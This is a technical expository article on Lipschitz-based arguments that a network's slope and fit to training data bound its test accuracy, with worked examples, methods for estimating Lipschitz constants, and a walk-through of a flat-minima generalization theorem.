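# Lipschitz arguments that a network's robustness to input changes bounds its test accuracy

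## The argument in its simplest form

A Lipschitz argument infers how a classifier behaves on new inputs from its behaviour on known inputs and a limit on how fast its output can change between them. If a network classifies a point correctly and its output changes slowly, its prediction must stay the same for some distance around that point, so it also classifies any new input of the same class within that distance correctly. The argument appeals to people who study neural networks because large networks often do well on new data even though they have enough adjustable parameters to reproduce their training data exactly. An exact fit cannot explain this because it does not restrict what the network does elsewhere, whereas a limit on how fast the output changes does.

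A limit on slope also defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. A classifier is robust at a point if small changes to the input don't change its prediction. The argument therefore infers accuracy from robustness, and it needs more premises than the short version includes.

### Terms

A classifier here is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The training data are the labelled examples that developers use to set the network's parameters. The test data are labelled examples that they hold back, and test accuracy is the share of these that the network classifies correctly.

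A one-hot target is a label written as a vector. With the classes cat, dog and horse, the target for a dog is (0, 1, 0). An interpolating network outputs exactly the target on every training example, so it returns (0, 1, 0) for each training picture of a dog, and its training error is zero.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose the network scores a picture 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for a third class. The margin is 0.5 if the picture shows a dog, but −0.5 if it shows a cat, in which case the prediction is wrong. An interpolating network has a margin of exactly 1 at every training point.

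The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. (Training uses a different gradient, with respect to the weights.) For the function 3a + 4b, with inputs a and b, the input gradient is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so a step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction changes the output by 0.5. A network with several output scores has one input gradient per score, and these gradients are the rows of a matrix called the input Jacobian.

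The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, reserve the term for this smallest value in the same way; any larger number also satisfies the inequality and gives a valid but weaker guarantee. For a differentiable function with one output, on a domain that contains the straight line between any two of its points, L equals the greatest length that the input gradient reaches, as the survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, sets out. The function 3a + 4b thus has L = 5. With several outputs, the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any direction takes the place of the gradient's length.

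The nearest-training distance of a test point is its distance to the closest training point. With training points at (0, 0) and (3, 0), the test point (1, 0) has a nearest-training distance of 1.

### The proof

Suppose f maps a training point x_i with label y exactly to the one-hot vector for y. Let x be another input, and let v = f(x) − f(x_i). At x, class y has the score 1 + v_y and any other class j has the score v_j, so j can tie with y or overtake it only if v_j − v_y is at least 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two coordinates of a vector can differ by at most √2 times the vector's length, with equality when the two are equal and opposite and all the others are zero. Class y therefore still has the highest score if ‖v‖, the distance from f(x) to the one-hot vector, is less than 1/√2, about 0.707.

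No threshold larger than 1/√2 would work, because with two classes the output (½, ½) is a tie and lies 1/√2 from (1, 0). *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) applies the argument to networks that generalize long after they have fitted their training data. It uses the stricter threshold ½, which is valid but gives a smaller radius.

Now the slope comes in. Since ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x_i‖, the output stays within the threshold whenever

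‖x − x_i‖ < 1/(√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. An interpolating network with Lipschitz constant L predicts y everywhere inside the ball of that radius around x_i.

The same steps work for a network that does not output one-hot vectors. If the margin at x_i is m, moving the input by a distance d lowers the margin by at most √2·L·d, so the certified radius is m/(√2·L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) and used it to certify image classifiers. The factor √2 applies when distances are Euclidean. If we instead measure input and output distances by the largest change in any coordinate, the factor is 2, a case of the general formula that Luo and colleagues give.

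Rescaling the outputs does not change the radius. Multiplying every score by 10 makes both the margin and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but leaves their ratio and all the predictions the same. A small L therefore means little by itself. As Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), dividing a network's outputs by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same decisions. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% training accuracy. No network can predict random labels on new images better than chance, so the low constant guaranteed nothing about test accuracy. The size of L is informative only when the scale of the outputs is fixed, and fitting one-hot targets exactly fixes it by setting the margin to 1.

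### What follows, and from what

The conclusion for a whole test set is this: test accuracy is at least the share of test points that have a training point with the same label at a distance of less than 1/(√2·L). That share is the guaranteed accuracy. It rests on four premises:

1. Exact fit: the network's output equals the one-hot target at every training point.
2. Bounded slope: the network has a known Lipschitz constant L, or at least a known upper bound on it.
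3. Closeness: the test point lies within the certified radius of a training point.
4. Matching label: that training point has the test point's true label.

Exact fit is the easiest premise to relax. A network that misses its targets slightly still has a positive margin at its training points, and the margin form of the argument gives a smaller radius. Where the margin is zero or negative, the argument gives no radius.

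Unless a function's slope is bounded, fitting the training points exactly guarantees nothing about its values between them. *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation* (De Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this by inventing an extra data point very close to a real one, giving it a very different target value, and fitting a function to it along with the original data. The resulting function still fits the original data exactly, but its slope can be made arbitrarily large.

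The test point must be close to a training point and have the same label. Both conditions concern the data, and no property of the network can replace them. If the test point lies outside the certified radius, the inequality allows any prediction. If it lies inside but the labels differ, the proof shows that the network gets the test point wrong. The error bound in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) adds the Lipschitz constant times the distance between inputs to the difference between their labels, so a smaller Lipschitz constant shrinks only the first term. Tan and Huang's theorem requires a close training point but does not state that its label must match, and as worded it needs that condition.

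When the targets are real numbers, the argument can assume, instead of a matching label, that a true function g with Lipschitz constant L_g generated the data. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that the error at x of a network with Lipschitz constant L is then at most (L + L_g) times the distance from x to the nearest training point, plus any noise in the data and any error in the fit. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the same kind of bound, with one known constant for both functions, calls it trivial, and looks for a tighter one by tracking the error layer by layer. Class labels do not fit this scheme directly because they jump at the boundary between classes. Points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite L_g covers them all.

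The argument uses no probability, so it holds for any test set, however it was collected. However, computing the guaranteed accuracy requires the test points and their labels. Bounds that do not use them need statistical assumptions.

The argument also cannot guarantee a higher accuracy than that of the 1-NN rule, which gives each point the label of its nearest training point, even if the network itself does much better. Certified balls around training points with different labels cannot overlap, because the network would have to predict two classes at once in the overlap. So if a test point lies inside a certified ball, its nearest training point has the same label as the centre of that ball, and the network makes the same prediction there as the 1-NN rule.

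### An example in the plane

Two red training points are at (0, 0) and (0, 3), and two blue ones are at (3, 0) and (3, 3). The network returns the red score 1 − a/3 and the blue score a/3, where a is the horizontal coordinate. It fits all four points exactly. A horizontal step of length 1 changes each score by ⅓, so the output moves by √2/3, and the Lipschitz constant is L = √2/3 ≈ 0.47. The certified radius is 1/(√2·L) = 1.5.

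No interpolating network could have a smaller constant here, because the output must move a distance of √2, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the input moves a distance of 3, from (0, 0) to (3, 0). *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) gives the corresponding minimum for labels written as +1 and −1, which is 2 divided by the smallest distance between inputs with opposite labels. In both encodings, the certified radius is at most half that distance.

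A second, steeper network has twice the L. Its red score stays at 1 until a = 0.75, falls in a straight line to 0 at a = 2.25 and stays there, and its blue score is 1 minus the red score. This network also fits the four training points, its constant is 2√2/3 ≈ 0.94, and its certified radius is 0.75. The table compares the two networks on five test points.

| Test point | True label | Nearest training point | Distance | Guaranteed at L ≈ 0.47 | Guaranteed at L ≈ 0.94 | Prediction of both networks |
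|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | red | (0, 0), red | 0.71 | yes | yes | red |
| (2, 2) | blue | (3, 3), blue | 1.41 | yes | no | blue |
| (2.5, 3) | blue | (3, 3), blue | 0.50 | yes | yes | blue |
| (0.9, 1.6) | red | (0, 3), red | 1.66 | no | no | red |
| (2.2, 0.4) | red | (3, 0), blue | 0.89 | no | no | blue |

The guaranteed accuracy at the lower slope is three out of five, or 60%. Doubling L halves the radius and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 40%. Both networks have an actual accuracy of 80% because they have the same decision boundary, the vertical line a = 1.5.

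The network classifies the point (0.9, 1.6) correctly, but the argument does not guarantee it. The bound assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate in every direction, and the point is too far from the training data for such a bound to cover it. Most of that distance is vertical, however, and the scores do not change vertically at all. The point (2.2, 0.4) is well within 1.5 of a training point of the other class, so at the lower slope the argument proves that the prediction there is wrong.

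### Robustness and accuracy

"Robust" can describe a network at its training points or at its test points, and neither is the same as being accurate.

The certified radius guarantees robustness at training points. It is a lower bound on the radius of the largest ball around a training point in which the classifier keeps returning that point's label. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) defines this exact radius and calls it the classification margin, although it is a distance between inputs and not a difference between scores. For the steeper network in the plane, the ball around (0, 0) has a radius of 1.5, but the slope bound certifies only half of that.

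Robustness at a test point is how far one can move the input before the prediction changes. It does not depend on the true label, so a prediction can be robust and wrong. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, therefore use a separate term, astuteness, for the share of examples on which a classifier is both correct and robust out to a radius s. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) notes that astuteness equals accuracy at s = 0.

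The Lipschitz argument also gives some robustness at test points, but less than at training points. If a test point is at distance d from a training point with certified radius r, its prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only within a radius of r − d. In the example with r = 1.5, this radius is about 0.79 at (0.5, 0.5) and less than 0.09 at (2, 2).

A constant classifier returns the same scores for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and no input change can alter its prediction, yet its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. Wang and colleagues observe that only a constant classifier can have a robustness radius above some fixed minimum everywhere, because any other classifier has a decision boundary with points right beside it. Tsuzuku and colleagues met the same problem in training, where constant functions become the best solution if the required certified radius is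 extremely large. A network that fits the training data exactly cannot be constant if the data contain at least two classes.

Experiments also show that a network can become more robust at training points while becoming less robust at test points. In adversarial training, developers train a network on inputs perturbed in the most damaging way they can find. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, ran it for 200 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy on perturbed test images peaked at pass 108 and then declined, while the error on perturbed training images kept falling. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists this gap between training and test robustness among the field's persistent problems. The gap is compatible with the Lipschitz argument, because stability in a small ball around a training image constrains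 the network at a test image only if the ball reaches that test image.

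## Slope at a point, slope nearby and slope everywhere

The proof uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, but it only compares a test point x with one training point x_i, and the function's behavior far from both doesn't affect that comparison. Papers use three measures of slope, sometimes under the same name. The pointwise slope is the length of the input gradient, or the largest stretch factor of the input Jacobian, at one point, usually a training point. The local Lipschitz constant covers a region, such as a ball around x_i or the straight segment from x_i to x, and on a convex region it equals the largest pointwise slope there. The global Lipschitz constant L covers all inputs.

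The proof needs only the local constant on the segment. Let d be the distance from x_i to x, u the unit vector pointing from x_i to x, and J the input Jacobian. For a differentiable f, adding up the changes along the segment gives

f(x) − f(x_i) = ∫₀ᵈ J(x_i + s·u)·u ds,

so the output changes by at most d times the largest slope on the segment. The global constant is at least as large as that slope, so it also gives a valid guarantee, though often for a smaller radius. The slope at x_i alone may be smaller than the slope further along, so it guarantees nothing. A bound L_R that holds only in a ball of radius R certifies a radius of m/(√2·L_R) or R, whichever is smaller, where m is the margin at x_i.

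The steeper of the two networks in the plane has constant scores near all four training points, so its pointwise slope there is 0. Its global Lipschitz constant certifies only half of the exact radius of 1.5, but integrating the slope gives the full radius. To the right of (0, 0), the slope is 0 up to a distance of 0.75 and 0.94 from there to 1.5, so the output reaches the threshold of 0.707 only at a distance of 1.5.

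### Zero gradient at every training point

A function can fit its training data exactly, have a gradient of zero at every training point and still be wrong on much of the space between them. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, with red training points at 0, 1 and 2 and blue ones at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The true label is red below 2.25 and blue above it. A function with red score cos²(πx) and blue score sin²(πx) fits all six points exactly. The derivative of the red score is −π·sin(2πx), which is zero at every multiple of ½ and therefore at every training point.

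At x = ½, however, the red score is 0 and the blue score is 1, so the prediction is wrong by the widest possible margin. Between 0 and 4.5 the function is wrong on four intervals of length ½, or 44% of the range. The argument's conditions on the data hold. No point in the range is more than 0.5 from a training point, and the nearest training point always has the right label, so the 1-NN rule makes no mistakes. The error comes from the slope, which reaches √2·π ≈ 4.44 between the training points. Using that value for L gives a certified radius of 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16, while the exact radius is 0.25. Using the slope at the training points instead would give an infinite radius.

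Replacing π with 3π, 5π or any other odd multiple keeps the exact fit and the zero gradients but makes the function steeper between the training points. Flat minima of the training loss, which limit the gradient at the training points, therefore cannot rule out such functions by themselves.

### Two repairs

One repair assumes that the gradient itself changes slowly. A gradient-Lipschitz constant β is a number for which ‖J(x) − J(x′)‖ ≤ β·‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. At a distance s from x_i, the slope is then at most ‖J(x_i)‖ + β·s. Using the largest value on the segment, at s = d, gives

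change in output ≤ d·(‖J(x_i)‖ + β·d).

Integrating the slope instead replaces β·d with ½·β·d. In the cosine example, β is 2√2·π² ≈ 27.9 and the gradient is zero at the training points. The first form certifies a radius of 0.16, and the integrated form certifies 0.225.

This repair fails for networks that use ReLU, a common activation function (the nonlinear step between a network's layers). ReLU returns max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Two inputs on either side of this jump can be arbitrarily close together while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite β exists. Suppose a ReLU network gives the red score 1 − max(0, 100x − 1). The gradient is zero at the training point x = 0 and stays zero until x = 0.01, so it can't be used there to predict that the score will fall to 0 by x = 0.02. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh do have a finite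 β.

The other repair bounds the slope along the whole segment directly. It works for ReLU networks because they are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces. On each piece that the segment crosses, the output changes by at most that piece's slope times the length of the crossing, so the total change is at most d times the steepest slope. If the segment runs along a kink, where the gradient does not exist, the bound must cover every piece that touches the segment. Luo and colleagues state a formal version for convex functions, using limits of nearby gradients. The upper bound also holds without convexity, which follows from shifting the segment slightly off the kink and using the continuity of f.

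### Computing the constants

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. No known algorithm therefore does it efficiently for every network, so researchers use upper bounds and lower estimates. Only an upper bound gives a valid certified radius.

The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W has a constant equal to the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, and ReLU has a constant of 1. The product can be far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most. Consider a network with two inputs and three weight matrices, with a ReLU after the first and after the second:

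W₁ = diag(3, 1), W₂ = diag(1, 3), W₃ = diag(3, 1).

Here diag(3, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 3, so the product bound is 27. But the network multiplies a positive first coordinate by 3·1·3 = 9 and a positive second one by 1·3·1 = 3, and it sends negative coordinates to 0. Its true Lipschitz constant is 9, so the bound is three times too large and the certified radius three times too small. The error grows with depth. For 50 layers that alternate in this way, the product bound is 3⁵⁰ and the true constant is 3²⁵, which is almost 12 orders of magnitude smaller.

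ReLU can also make the product of the weight matrices' norms larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network sends a number x to the pair (x, −x), applies ReLU and adds the two results. Both weight matrices have a norm of √2, so the product is 2. But ReLU always sets one of the two numbers to zero, so the network computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Tighter bounds account for how the layers interact. For any two inputs, the output of a ReLU changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that combines these inequalities for all units and searches for the weighting that gives the smallest bound. For the two small networks above, it finds the true constants, 9 and 1. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that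 can be solved in polynomial time but takes a lot of computation for large networks. Xue and colleagues split its one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the search without loosening the bound. Even so, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP methods generally remain much less scalable than the product of layer norms.

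Transformers, the networks behind most language models, cause a further difficulty. Their attention layers mix the parts of an input using weights that depend on the input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the slope of such a layer grows without limit as its inputs grow, so the layer has no finite global constant, though it has a finite one on any bounded ball. Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, is not the cause, because Luo and colleagues prove that its constant is ½, where earlier papers had used 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports a measured value of 0.4999 on attention scores from the language model GPT-2, so the bound could hardly be lowered.

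A lower estimate is the largest slope observed, either at a sample of points or by searching for steep places. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) used gradient ascent to search around the states that a small model visits while it traces lines. The estimates levelled off at around 400 on longer problems, with a maximum of 580, and the paper notes that they are not certified upper bounds. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models with very coarsely rounded weights, treats the sampled value as more accurate than the product bound. Using the sampled value is reasonable for comparing networks, but a radius computed from a lower estimate may be too large. In the cosine example, sampling at the training points would give an estimate of 0.

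### How far apart the upper and lower estimates are

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed upper and lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant for ordinary networks, trained without explicit control of the slope. The upper estimate is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the lower estimate is the largest Jacobian norm at the training points. They also tracked the average norm, but warn that it can be much smaller than the largest and cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant by itself.

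For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the lower estimate was computed over 200,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The upper estimate was about 40 orders of magnitude larger and was already around 10²⁷ before training began.

The true constant could lie anywhere in that gap. To find out where, Khromov and Singh trained a ReLU network with three weight layers on 45 points in the plane, where sampling a million locations was feasible. The lower estimate was 135.8, the largest sampled slope was 144.2, and the product was 389.1. The steepest places were near the decision boundary, and training points lay close to that boundary.

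Nobody can sample the space of photographs that densely. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the pair instead took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest gradients and measured the slope at the midpoints between them. The gradient norms rose by a factor of less than two. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the lower estimate is close to the largest slope in the region where the data lie. A search can miss a narrow steep area that a guarantee would have to cover.

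Both estimates grew during training. In a fully connected ReLU network with 256 hidden units, trained on a set of short one-dimensional signals, the lower estimate grew 63-fold and the upper one 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold. More training examples also made the trained function steeper, with the lower estimate growing roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.37. Adding data therefore brings training points closer to the test points but also shrinks the certified radius around each training point.

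In convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across the whole image) trained on CIFAR-10, the lower estimate rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40. Both this estimate and the test loss peaked near the width at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images. Among the wider networks, smoother ones therefore generalized better, but this correlation is not an instance of the Lipschitz argument. A slope of 106 also can't be converted into a radius without the margins, because the cross-entropy training loss does not fix the output scale.

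Larger networks have not narrowed the gap. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention layers to give the network a finite Lipschitz bound and limited the weight norms throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) in internet text. To match an unconstrained baseline's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. In that network, the largest internal activation they saw over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which they take as a sign that the bound is loose. Activation size doesn't measure slope, however, so the network's true Lipschitz constant remains unknown.

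In the same study, two small CIFAR-10 networks reached the same test accuracy, about 45%, even though their upper bounds differed 500-fold (15.2 and 7,618.8). The network with the smaller upper bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial perturbations.

### Networks built to have a constant of at most 1

Developers can avoid estimating the Lipschitz constant by building every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this but can leave the bound as loose as before. In the three-layer example, the product bound becomes 1 and the true constant becomes ⅓, so the bound is still three times too large.

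Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector and so have no weakly stretched directions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that the product bound can be tight when all the weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so. The activation function matters too, since ReLU shortens vectors by setting their negative coordinates to zero. Their image classifier, LipNeXt, instead takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

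Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain such weights:

- **Penalty.** The training loss includes a term that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This keeps W close to orthogonal but does not strictly enforce the limit.
- **Parameterization.** The optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns it into an orthogonal one. With A = θ − θᵀ, for example, the matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is always orthogonal.
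- **Optimization on the manifold.** W starts out orthogonal, and each training step moves it along the set of orthogonal matrices.

LipNeXt uses the last of these. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, because a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. With two billion parameters, it reached 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and for 41.2% of the test images the prediction was both correct and provably stable within a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Earlier networks of this type reached at most 40.7% at the smaller radius. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

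Each ball behind these certified figures is centred on a test image, not a training image, so the figures are not guaranteed accuracies in the Lipschitz argument's sense.

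## How flat minima limit the input gradient

Most networks have no built-in limit on their slope, but Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary training often limits it anyway. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, tends to settle in flat minima of the training loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Ma and Ying show that the input gradient at the training points must also be small at these minima, provided that the first-layer weights are not too large.

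### From weights to inputs

Nearly every network begins by multiplying the input x by a weight matrix W₁, and all later layers depend on x only through the product z = W₁x. Moving the input by a small step v changes z by W₁v, while adding a matrix V to W₁ with the input held fixed changes z by Vx. These changes are equal when V = W₁v·xᵀ/‖x‖², so a change of weights can have the same effect on z as any small change of input. The size of V (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is ‖W₁v‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W₁‖·‖v‖/‖x‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. An output that hardly changes with W₁ therefore can't change much with x, unless ‖W₁‖ is large or ‖x‖ is small.

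To make this exact for a network with one output, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to z. The chain rule gives

∇ₓf = W₁ᵀg and ∇_{W₁}f = g·xᵀ.

The length of the first is at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖, and the length of the second is exactly ‖g‖·‖x‖. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_{W₁}f‖.

For example, let W₁ = diag(2, 1), let the rest of the network add the two coordinates of z, and let x = (3, 4). The input gradient is (2, 1), with length 2.24. The gradient with respect to W₁ has length √2·5 ≈ 7.07, so the bound is (2/5)·7.07 ≈ 2.83.

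The next step brings in sharpness, the trace of the second-derivative matrix of the training loss. Ma and Ying use the squared-error loss, (1/2n)·Σ(f(x_i) − y_i)², where n is the number of training examples. Its second derivative has one part made of products of first derivatives of f and another that multiplies each example's error by a second derivative of f. An interpolating network has no errors, so the second part vanishes and

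sharpness = (1/n) · Σ‖∇_W f(x_i)‖²,

where W stands for all the weights. (Ma and Ying call this quantity "flatness", although it is lower at flatter minima.) The first-layer weights are only some of the weights, so ‖∇_{W₁}f‖ is at most ‖∇_W f‖, and

(1/n) · Σ‖∇ₓf(x_i)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min‖x_i‖²) · sharpness.

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) extends this to networks with several outputs and shows that a small fitting error changes the formula for sharpness only slightly. The argument does not apply to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because large weights can make the loss's second derivatives tiny regardless of the function's slope.

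The inequality limits only an average over training points. With 50,000 points, the slope at one of them could be √50,000 ≈ 224 times the root-mean-square value. The Lipschitz argument also needs a limit on the slope between training points, which the inequality does not provide.

The input slope is similarly linked to the first layer's bias, the vector that many networks add to W₁x. The gradient of the output with respect to this bias is g, so the input slope is at least ‖g‖ times the smallest singular value of W₁ and at most ‖g‖ times the largest. These singular values are the least and greatest factors by which W₁ stretches a vector. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) uses this to estimate the slope from training. It divides the length of each SGD step of the bias by the learning rate and by the magnitude of the derivative of the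 loss with respect to the output, which gives ‖g‖. The upper limit on the slope is more useful than the lower one, since the smallest singular value may be close to zero.

### How SGD excludes sharp minima

At each step, SGD picks a random batch of B training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and subtracts η times this gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate.

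Suppose a network has one weight and fits its one training example exactly, and let a be the derivative of the output with respect to the weight. If the weight is slightly off, each SGD step with learning rate η multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηa², so the deviation grows if a² is more than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a minimum with a² = 25, each step multiplies the deviation by −1.5, and SGD moves away. A higher learning rate lowers the limit and so excludes more minima. With many weights and all the data in every batch, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix must be at most 2/η. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) define a stable minimum by this condition in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*.

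Random batches make the deviation random as well. Ma and Ying call a minimum linearly stable of order k if the k-th moments of the deviation stay bounded, that is, the averages of all products of k of its entries. They replace the loss near the minimum by its quadratic approximation, hence "linearly". For each weight j, they prove that stability of order k implies

(1/n) · Σ a_{ij}^{2k} ≤ 2ᵏ·B^{k−1}/ηᵏ,

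where a_{ij} is the derivative of the output at x_i with respect to weight j. For k = 1, adding this up over all w weights gives a sharpness of at most 2w/η. That is a weak limit for a large network, since 10 million weights and η = 0.1 allow a sharpness of 200 million.

A guarantee around every training point needs a bound on the worst example. An average over n examples limits the largest to n times that average. Ma and Ying conclude that at every training point the weight gradient has a 2k-norm of at most

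G = (2nw/B)^{1/(2k)} · √(2B/η).

The 2k-norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power 2k, adds the results and takes the 2k-th root, so for k = 1 it is ordinary length. The table gives G for 50,000 training examples, 10 million weights, B = 100 and η = 0.1.

| Order k | (2nw/B)^(1/2k) | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2 | 316 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 450 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 140 |
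| limit of large k | 1 | 45 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks because the norm also changes with k. For example, a gradient with 10 million entries of 63 each has a 20-norm of about 141 but a Euclidean norm of about 200,000.

High-order stability is also a strong requirement, because rare large values dominate high powers. Suppose that a network has one weight, each batch holds one example, and one example in 50,000 multiplies the deviation by a factor c. For even k, stability then requires cᵏ/50,000 to be at most 1, so c can be as large as 224 for k = 2 but only 2.95 for k = 10. As k grows, the largest allowed c approaches 1, so in the limit no batch may enlarge the deviation. Ma and Ying assume stability of the required order. Their experiments compute gradient moments up to k = 3 but do not test stability.

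### From the training points to their surroundings

A change in the first-layer weights can also reproduce a finite change in the input. For an input x near a training point x_i, some first-layer matrix W₁′ satisfies W₁′x_i = W₁x and differs from the original matrix W₁ by at most ‖W₁‖·‖x − x_i‖/‖x_i‖. The network with W₁′ gives the same output at x_i as the original network gives at x. So if a bound on the weight gradient at x_i still holds after small changes to the weights, it also bounds the input gradient around x_i.

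Ma and Ying therefore assume local smoothness. For all weights W′ within a distance ρ of the trained weights W,

‖∇_W f(x_i, W′)‖ ≤ C · (‖∇_W f(x_i, W)‖ + 1),

with both lengths in the 2k-norm. The input gradient is then at most

C · (‖W₁ᵀ‖/‖x_i‖) · (‖∇_W f(x_i, W)‖ + 1)

everywhere within a distance of ρ·‖x_i‖/‖W₁‖ of x_i, where the norms in the gradient bound are again 2k-norms and those in the distance are ordinary ones. Unlike a finite gradient-Lipschitz constant β, this condition lets the gradient jump, so ReLU networks can meet it. In fact, some finite C exists for any ReLU network, because its weight gradient is bounded on a bounded set of weights. What matters is how large C is, and Ma and Ying do not measure it.

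The cosine function from the previous section shows why the "+ 1" and the norm of W₁ are needed. Its red score is cos²(ax) with a = π, so a acts as the first-layer weight. The derivative with respect to a is −x·sin(2ax), which is zero at every training point, so the sharpness is zero. At a training point x_i other than 0, the local smoothness condition holds with C = x_i, and the bound on the slope is x_i·(π/x_i)·(0 + 1) = π. This equals the largest slope the red score reaches between the training points. For the steeper version with a = 3π, sharpness and C stay the same, but the bound triples because the first-layer weight does.

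### The generalization theorem

Ma and Ying's theorem bounds the expected squared error on new inputs. It assumes the following:

- The network has one output, and the training inputs are n independent draws from the distribution of the data.
- A function f\* generates the targets without noise. The absolute values of f\* and of the network's output never exceed M₁, and the gradient of f\* never exceeds M₂ in length.
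- The training points cover the data. With probability at least 1 − ε₁ over the draw of the training set, a new input has a chance of less than ε₂ of lying farther than δ from every training point.
- With probability at least 1 − ε₁, SGD finds an interpolating solution that is linearly stable of order k.
- Local smoothness holds at that solution for every training point, with ρ at least δ·‖W₁‖/min‖x_i‖.

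With probability at least 1 − 2ε₁, the expected squared error is then at most

2d·C²·(‖W₁ᵀ‖²/min‖x_i‖²)·(G + 1)²·δ² + 2M₂²·δ² + 4M₁²·ε₂,

where d is the number of input coordinates and the norms of W₁ᵀ and x_i are 2k-norms. The first term bounds how far the network's output can move between a training point and a new input, and the second does the same for f\*. The third covers inputs that are too far from the training data. If the targets are +1 and −1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the theorem also limits the share of wrong predictions. As in De Oliveira and colleagues' bound, a limit on the slope of the true function replaces the premise of matching labels, which for such targets requires a gap between the classes.

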